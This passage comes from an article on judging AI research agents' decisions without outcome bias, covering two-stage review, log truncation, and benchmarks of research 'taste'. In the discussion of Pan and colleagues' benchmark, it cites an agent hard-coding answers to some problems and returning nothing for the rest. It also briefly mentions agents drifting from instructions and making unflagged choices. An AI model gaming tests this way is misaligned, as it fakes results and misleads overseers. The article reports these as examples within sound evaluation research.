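| Higher final score | 178 | 103 | 19 |
| Larger contribution, according to the judge | 178 | 109 | 13 |

The totals nearly match, probably because the judge usually credited whichever agent had won, though they could also match if it often disagreed with the scores on individual pairs. Crediting the winner isn't necessarily a mistake, since the question was about contributions to the result, but it means the 60.8% shouldn't be read as a measure of which agent made better decisions.

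Assessments made before the outcomes were revealed come closer to measuring decision quality. On the neural network tasks, the judge making these assessments preferred the untrained agent in 53 pairs and the trained agent in 45, with two ties. But the trained agent got the higher final score in 55 pairs and the untrained agent in 45. Both margins are small enough to be due to chance. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the trained agent's advantage came from decisions with larger effects on the result, not from a uniformly better research process.

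The outcome wasn't fully hidden at the first stage, because proxy feedback shows roughly how a run is going. But this feedback was sometimes badly misleading. In one neural network task, the trained agent reached a proxy score of 0.985 but scored 0 in the final evaluation.

Samanta and colleagues also counted particular behaviors. The trained agent ran a test that distinguished between competing ideas in 28.0% of its runs, compared with 16.8% for the untrained agent, and it got stuck on minor variants of an unproductive idea in 18.8% of runs, compared with 33.5%. But these counts come from the judge's second reading, after it saw the scores. If a good score makes a judge more likely to notice good behavior, part of the difference is outcome bias. Counting the behaviors before revealing the scores would have avoided this.

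The study describes no test of whether the outcomes biased the judge. Samanta and colleagues call their behavioral analysis descriptive and say that human evaluation is still needed. The researchers could easily test for this bias by repeating the second reading with the two final scores swapped and checking whether the judge gives different answers about which decisions were reasonable when made.

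### When a rating changes after the reveal

One of the equation tasks shows how hard these changes can be to interpret. The trained agent had to find a formula for the speed of a chemical reaction. It noted in a work order that its best candidate relied on a constant taken from the largest value in the data and might not hold outside the observed range. It then refined the formula, which cut the validation error to less than a thousandth of its earlier value, and submitted the refined version. That formula scored 0 in the final evaluation, while the untrained agent's simpler formula scored 0.9998. Samanta and colleagues consider the trained agent's choice reasonable given the measurements available, despite the risk it had noted.

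Suppose a human reviewer first rates this choice as reasonable, then learns about the 0 and lowers the rating, citing the agent's own warning, which was already in the log at the first stage. If the reviewer had weighed the warning then, the outcome has only made it stand out more, and the change is probably bias. If the reviewer had overlooked it, the lower rating may be more accurate. A list of reasons written at the first stage helps to tell which happened.

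Reviewers can give several kinds of reasons for changing a rating. The examples here are for decision B in the pilot example, after a reviewer learns that the dropped hypothesis was right.

| Reason for lowering the rating | How to treat the change |
| --- | --- |
| "The agent missed a real discovery." | Outcome bias, so keep the first rating |
| "I hadn't noticed how small the dataset was." | A correction, if reviewers recheck just as carefully when the hypothesis was wrong |
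| "A third of the labels were blank, and the agent could have seen that by opening the file." | New information about the decision, so accept the change |
| "The effect only appears in data that nobody had collected yet." | Hindsight, so keep the first rating |

The reviewer can usefully ask whether the same criticism would apply if the run had ended the other way. It would for the blank labels, but not for the missed discovery.

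The reason a reviewer gives for changing a rating may not be what caused the change, as the study of doctors who supervise trainees showed. To check the reason about the blank labels, evaluators can add that fact to the masked log and have new reviewers rate it without seeing the outcome. If they give lower ratings than reviewers who weren't told about the labels, the fact justifies at least part of the change.

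Two-stage review also provides the ratings needed for the consistency check described earlier. Suppose 30% of runs succeed, and reviewers raise their ratings by 0.2 points on average after a success and lower them by 0.6 after a failure. The average change is

0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.36.

If reviewers know the success rate, their rating changes after seeing the result should average close to zero, so these reviewers are lowering ratings too much for failure or raising them too little for success.

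A reviewer who commits to a rating first may resist an outcome that would have swayed someone who saw it at the start, so a small change after the reveal doesn't show that outcomes have little effect on reviewers in general. People like to be consistent, and many of Baron and Hershey's students repeated an earlier answer because they remembered it. This resistance helps when the goal is accurate ratings, but it makes two-stage review a poor way to measure outcome bias. Some ratings will also change just because the reviewer reads the log twice. To estimate how many, evaluators can ask a few reviewers to rate the masked log a second time before they learn the outcome.

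## Cutting the log off at the decision

Masking is difficult because an agent's later steps reveal how its experiment went. Truncation removes those steps by ending the log at a decision point. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark this way in *The Tasteful Agent*. They cut off agents' logs at points where two directions were open and asked 14 language models which direction was better. The benchmark has 502 questions, 112 from AI research tasks and the rest from software engineering.

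Experts can read truncated logs too, but to judge an agent's decision they also need to see what the agent chose and why.

### The procedure

1. List the run's decision points without using its ending to pick them.
2. Show the reviewer the log up to the point where the agent starts weighing its options, and ask what they would do next and why.
3. Show the agent's reasoning and choice, but not the result. Ask how good the choice was given what the agent knew or could have found out, then lock the rating and the reasons.
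4. Show the next stretch of the log, up to the next decision point, and repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 need the log cut at slightly different points. For step 2, the cut should come before the agent's thought as well as its action, because the thought usually reveals the choice. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents notice risks, cuts each log this way. For step 3, evaluators can follow *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose prefixes include the action but not what the environment returned.

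When an agent uses sub-agents that work in parallel, the cut should be based on what the main agent had received when it made the decision. A sub-agent's report that arrived an hour later belongs after the cut, even if the sub-agent started work before the decision. If the software had already compacted the agent's history, the reviewer should get the compacted version as well as the full log up to the cut, to see what was still in the agent's context. The display shouldn't show the length of the whole log, since a reviewer who sees "step 40 of 41" can infer that the agent stopped almost immediately after the decision.

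A truncated log can still contain clues about how the run will end. Yan and colleagues' AI judge inferred something about the hidden result from the first four actions alone. A reviewer may fairly use such clues because they come from work the agent had already done.

### Whether the reviewer answers before seeing the agent's choice

Reviewers should usually say what they would do before they see what the agent did. Agents explain their choices fluently, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may never think of the alternatives. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who work with agents, one participant reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out the options with reasons. Those recommendations may have been good, but we can't tell from an opinion formed after reading them.

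Answering first takes longer and can make reviewers unfair in a different way, because they may treat their own answer as the correct one. Research decisions often have several good answers. If three options are equally good, and the agent and the reviewer each pick one at random, they will disagree two-thirds of the time without either making a mistake. In step 3, reviewers should therefore judge whether the agent's choice was good, and they should feel free to rate it above their own.

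Showing the agent's choice first is quicker and may suit reviewers who work outside their specialty, but reviewers then can't give an independent answer. If expert time is short, evaluators could ask for independent answers on a random subset of decisions and check whether ratings on that subset differ from the rest.

A ready-made list of options would save time too, but its wording can reveal the answer. Pan and colleagues had a model that knew how the runs had ended write both options for each question in neutral language. Four other models then tried to pick the better option without seeing the task or the log. All four were right on 1,080 of 1,809 questions (60%), when guessing would give about 6%. Some of the worse options were plainly bad, such as hard-coding the answers to three problems and returning nothing for the rest. Still, it seems hard to write neutral options when you know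 which one worked. Pan and colleagues discarded the questions that all four models got right, but asking the reviewer an open question avoids the problem.

### The pilot example, one cut at a time

In the pilot example, a reviewer would see the log in this order:

| New material | What the reviewer does |
| --- | --- |
| Everything before the agent plans the small test | Says what they would do next |
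| The agent's plan for the small test | Rates decision A, and the evaluator locks the rating |
| The null result | Says what they would do next |
| The agent's decision to drop the hypothesis | Rates decision B, and the evaluator locks the rating |

Cutting the log before the null result hides the outcome of decision A from the reviewer. The reviewer needs the null result to rate decision B, so they have to finalize their rating of A before seeing the result.

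At the first cut, the reviewer can already work out what the small test could achieve. With even odds on the hypothesis, a 30% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of a positive result is

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175.

A positive result would have raised the probability of the hypothesis to 0.15 / 0.175 ≈ 0.86, while a null result lowers it only to 0.42. The test was likely to come out null and leave the question largely open, but it had some chance of giving strong support, so it was a reasonable choice if it took little time and compute.

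Before seeing the result, the reviewer can also write down what the agent should do if the test comes out null. On these numbers, the agent should probably run a larger test, unless it has something better to do. The reviewer can then judge decision B against a standard that the null result couldn't have influenced.

Cutting the log off at a decision removes only later outcomes, so a reviewer judging the twentieth decision in a run still sees how the first nineteen turned out. The agent knew those results too, so the reviewer should see them, but a run that has gone badly may make the next choice look worse than it is. The reviewer may also blame decision B for a weak test chosen at decision A. Giving A and B to different reviewers would stop one rating from influencing the other, but it would take more expert time.

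### Who picks the decision points

Cutting the log doesn't fully hide the ending if the person who chose the cuts knew it. Suppose 10% of the decisions in a log are poor, and someone who knows that the run failed is five times as likely to pick a poor decision for review as a sound one. The share of poor decisions among those picked is then

0.10 × 5 / (0.10 × 5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.36.

A reviewer who understands how the decisions were picked has reason to suspect each one before reading a word.

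The benchmark by Pan and colleagues shows how strong this leak can be. For 330 of its 502 questions, a model read a complete run and its outcome, and found a direction that the agent took, saw fail and replaced with one that worked. The log for each of these questions stops just before the agent took the failed direction. Cutting there does little harm when a model has to choose between two unlabeled directions. But if evaluators showed experts the agent's choice at those points and asked whether it was good, the benchmark's answer would always be no, and the experts would soon notice.

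Knowing how a project ended can also affect which decisions get listed. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extract 13,271 research decisions from the code histories of 599 projects that led to NeurIPS papers. The model's input included the title and abstract of each finished paper, partly to help it identify which code changes mattered to the research, so it may have missed work that the paper left out. It did pick up some of that work, since the researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of the decisions it extracted.

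One safeguard is for evaluators to write a rule for identifying decisions before they look at any run. Samanta and colleagues, for example, count each choice of investigation, and the choice to stop, as one research decision. Zeng and colleagues define 24 decision types in six categories, which could serve as a checklist. Rules are repeatable and take little effort to apply, but whoever applies them, whether a person or a language model, should read the log from the start and mark each decision before reading on. Evaluators should also apply the rule to a fair selection of runs. Shang and colleagues cut logs at fixed kinds of points, such as the step that first introduces a risk, but all 157 of their original logs came from a collection about risky situations, so human reviewers of those logs would quickly learn to expect a hazard.

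Rules also miss decisions that the agent never states. Researchers in the *Atlas* study said that agents made consequential choices about research direction without pointing them out. Sometimes the mistake is to carry on without making a choice. The personality agent in the shadow evaluation study stopped exploring after five hours, and a rule that looks for stated decisions would find nothing in the hours that followed, when the agent could have reconsidered. Evaluators can catch such omissions by also cutting the log at fixed intervals, such as after every tenth of the budget, and asking what the agent should do next.

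Random sampling represents a run fairly but wastes expert time, because most steps in a log are routine. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analyzed, the main agent produced 580 outputs. If 20 of them contained an important decision, a random sample of 30 would include only about one of those decisions.

People who haven't seen the ending can find subtler decisions than a rule can. They have to mark each decision as they come to it, since the next few pages will often show how it turned out. This is slow, and they will overlook some choices that seemed minor at the time but mattered a lot later. Someone who knows the ending finds those more easily, which is useful for debugging an agent.

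The best way to rate an agent is probably to combine the methods. A rule and a reader who doesn't know the ending produce a list of decisions, and evaluators draw a random sample from it, in the same way for successful and failed runs. If they add decisions picked with knowledge of the ending, they should report those ratings separately, because including them in the average would make the agent look worse than it is.

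### What truncation loses

A log that stops at a bad decision doesn't show whether the agent noticed and recovered. In the 330 questions just described, the agent did recover, and a reviewer who saw only the first choice would underrate the agent. The response to a failure is also a decision, so evaluators can avoid much of this problem by adding a cut just after the failure and asking for a separate rating of what the agent did next.

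Other qualities only show over a long stretch of work. An agent may choose a sound plan and then fail to follow it, or return to the same dead end several times, each time for a reason that seems plausible. Ineffective backtracking and drift from instructions, two of the five failure modes in the shadow evaluation study, are hard to see at any single point. Reviewers can rate these qualities for the whole run after all the decision ratings are locked, as in two-stage review. By then they know how the experiments went, so outcome bias can affect these ratings.

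Truncation can also make a quick test look like a poor choice when it was the first step of a longer plan. One research question in Pan and colleagues' benchmark is how to repair a language model whose word representations someone had corrupted. The agent could train the corrupted values or try rescaling them by various amounts. Training is scored as the better direction because it brought the model's error (its validation loss) down to 7.38, while the best rescaling only reached 10.15. But the agent had just found that the corrupted values were consistently smaller than those of an intact model, and it noted that training had timed out before. Trying a few rescalings first would have been a sensible check if the agent meant to train afterwards, which only the rest of the log can show.

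If the agent wrote down its plan before the test, the log up to the decision already contains it. In Samanta and colleagues' system, each work order states an objective, an approach and criteria for success, which gives reviewers much of what they need. A remark made after a disappointing result, such as "this was only a first check", is weaker evidence of the agent's plan, because the agent may have come up with it to explain the result.

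Liu and colleagues measured how much an AI judge's scoring of an agent's actions changes when it is given more of the log. The judge, a model called JEV that returns scores instead of text, scored 2,849 actions from 167 runs of short household tasks by whether each helped achieve the goal. Giving the judge an action's immediate result changed that action's rank within its run by an average of 1.95 places. Giving it the whole log changed the rank by an average of 3.30 places, in runs that averaged about 17 actions.

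In one task, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. With only the prefix, JEV scored putting the cold mug away at 0.79 out of 1 and opening the microwave at 0.20. With the whole log, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76. The later steps showed what the microwave was for, but the task had required a hot mug from the start, so a careful reviewer wouldn't have needed them. Liu and colleagues also asked whether actions helped, which is partly a question about outcomes, so the changes in ranking overstate what a reviewer of decision quality would lose without the later steps. The loss could still be real in research logs, where the purpose of a step is often less obvious.

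The later steps help when training an agent. A small model trained with JEV's scores completed 82.9% of the household tasks when JEV saw the whole log and 78.3% when JEV saw only the prefix.

Sometimes the information that separates a good direction from a bad one doesn't exist yet when the decision is made. Pan and colleagues had a model judge how far past the cut someone would have to read before the better direction was clearly justified. The 14 models tested answered 62.3% of questions correctly on average when the log already contained a decisive fact, but only 21.0% when the answer depended on substantial later work. Random guessing would score 25%, because each question appears twice with the options swapped and a model has to get both right. More reasoning made almost no difference for the two models on which it was tested, which suggests that they were limited more by missing information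 than by too little reasoning.

Pan and colleagues call the ability to pick the better direction "taste", and attribute these errors to a lack of it. That is fair if an expert in the field could have predicted the later work. If nobody could have, both directions were reasonable, and the benchmark is measuring luck. An expert reviewing an agent's log should be allowed to answer that it doesn't favor either option.

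### Judging research choices before the results exist

Several teams now test how well models judge research choices without seeing the results, but they define the right answer differently. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of AI safety researchers, while *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the results that a model's experiments later achieve.

| Study | What the model does | What counts as right | Result |
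| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kanke | Ranks five experiments it has proposed | AI auditors' favorite, chosen after the results | First choice matches in 38% of cases (chance: 20%) |
| Gong and colleagues | Predicts a project's next research decision | What the researchers did next | 1.33 out of 4, or 1.62 with advice from other projects |
| Baig and colleagues | Picks the better of two safety proposals | A confident researcher's preference | Best model 60% (chance: 50%) |
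| Pan and colleagues | Picks one of two directions in a log | The direction that worked out | Best model 59.7% (chance: 25%) |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Directs a series of experiments | The best human expert's score | Best model matches it with less than half the computing time |

Kanke's *rTaste* comes close to a full trial of truncation. Before anything ran, each agent proposed five small experiments, gave the probability that each would pass its threshold, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Two other models also judged how new each experiment was before it ran. The Brier score, the standard measure for such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192. Giving every experiment the pass rate seen on the other papers would have scored 0.240.

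A fresh copy of the same model forecast about as well as the agent after reading only the original paper and the five written plans. The difference was 0.006 in the agent's favor, with a 95% interval from 0.021 in its favor to 0.009 against. This suggests that a reviewer may sometimes need only a good written plan, not the whole prefix. But each plan had to be complete enough for a separate model to carry out, and few agent logs contain a plan that thorough.

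Forecasting success is also different from choosing well, because researchers learn nothing from an experiment that is sure to pass. The experiments the agents ranked first passed in 47% of cases and those they ranked last in 29%, so the agents tended to rank experiments higher when they were more likely to pass. Their top choice matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it matched more often than the experiment the agent had written down first.

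The auditors' ratings are the weak part of the design for studying decision quality, because the auditors had already seen the results. They were told not to rank experiments by whether they passed, but they still ranked sound experiments higher when these had passed. Kanke argues that the experiments that passed mostly gave clearer evidence, which may well be right, but outcome bias would produce the same pattern. Kanke has released the plans and results of all 415 experiments, so other researchers could test for outcome bias by having new auditors rate the plans alone and then again with the results.

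Gong and colleagues compare a model's proposal with what human researchers did next. A judge model gives the proposal up to 2 points for changing the same part of the project as the researchers did and up to 2 for making the same kind of change. On 134 projects with only one to three decisions, a small Gemini model averaged 1.33 out of 4. Advice distilled from the decision histories of other projects raised this score to 1.62, while advice from finished papers did not improve it. The histories seem to contain information about how research proceeds that is missing from the papers.

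A model can match the researchers without making a good decision. It gets full marks for predicting a step that they later abandoned, and low marks for a better idea that they never had. (An abandoned step isn't necessarily a mistake, since researchers routinely try things and drop them.) The model also has less information than the researchers had. It sees their earlier decisions but not most of the results that prompted them, because the extraction left out notebook outputs and the contents of log files. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scored more than 90,000 AI proposals partly by how well they match the papers a research community publishes. It has a similar limitation, because a good proposal that nobody else is working on would match poorly.

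TASTE is the best evidence here on how human experts judge research choices when no result is available. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another written for the same question, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion improved agreement only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, where it reached 68%, while overall agreement after discussion was 49%.

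To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal in about 77% of these pairs. This selection is sensible for testing models, but it removes close calls, and agent logs contain many of them. Reviewers of truncated logs will probably disagree a lot, so evaluators should ask several reviewers about each decision and record each reviewer's confidence.

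Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which rereading can fix. In 23% they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. An experiment might settle that kind of disagreement, but discussion can't.

Even perfect agreement would show only that experts prefer a proposal, not that it leads to better research. Ten researchers from two AI safety organizations may also share blind spots. Kanke cites work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated ideas written by language models as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. The first ratings may still have been right, since a good idea can fail, but this is a reason to check expert preferences against results.

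Jaffe and Sherburn's design judges research decisions by their results while reducing the effect of luck. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets reports, while a second model, the same in every run, writes all the code, which separates research choices from coding skill. Each model makes six attempts at each of eight tasks, which evens out some of the luck. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This score measures a whole series of decisions, so it can't identify the bad ones. But it could help validate expert reviews of truncated logs, because if the ratings are sound, agents whose decisions are rated higher should also do better on average over many runs.
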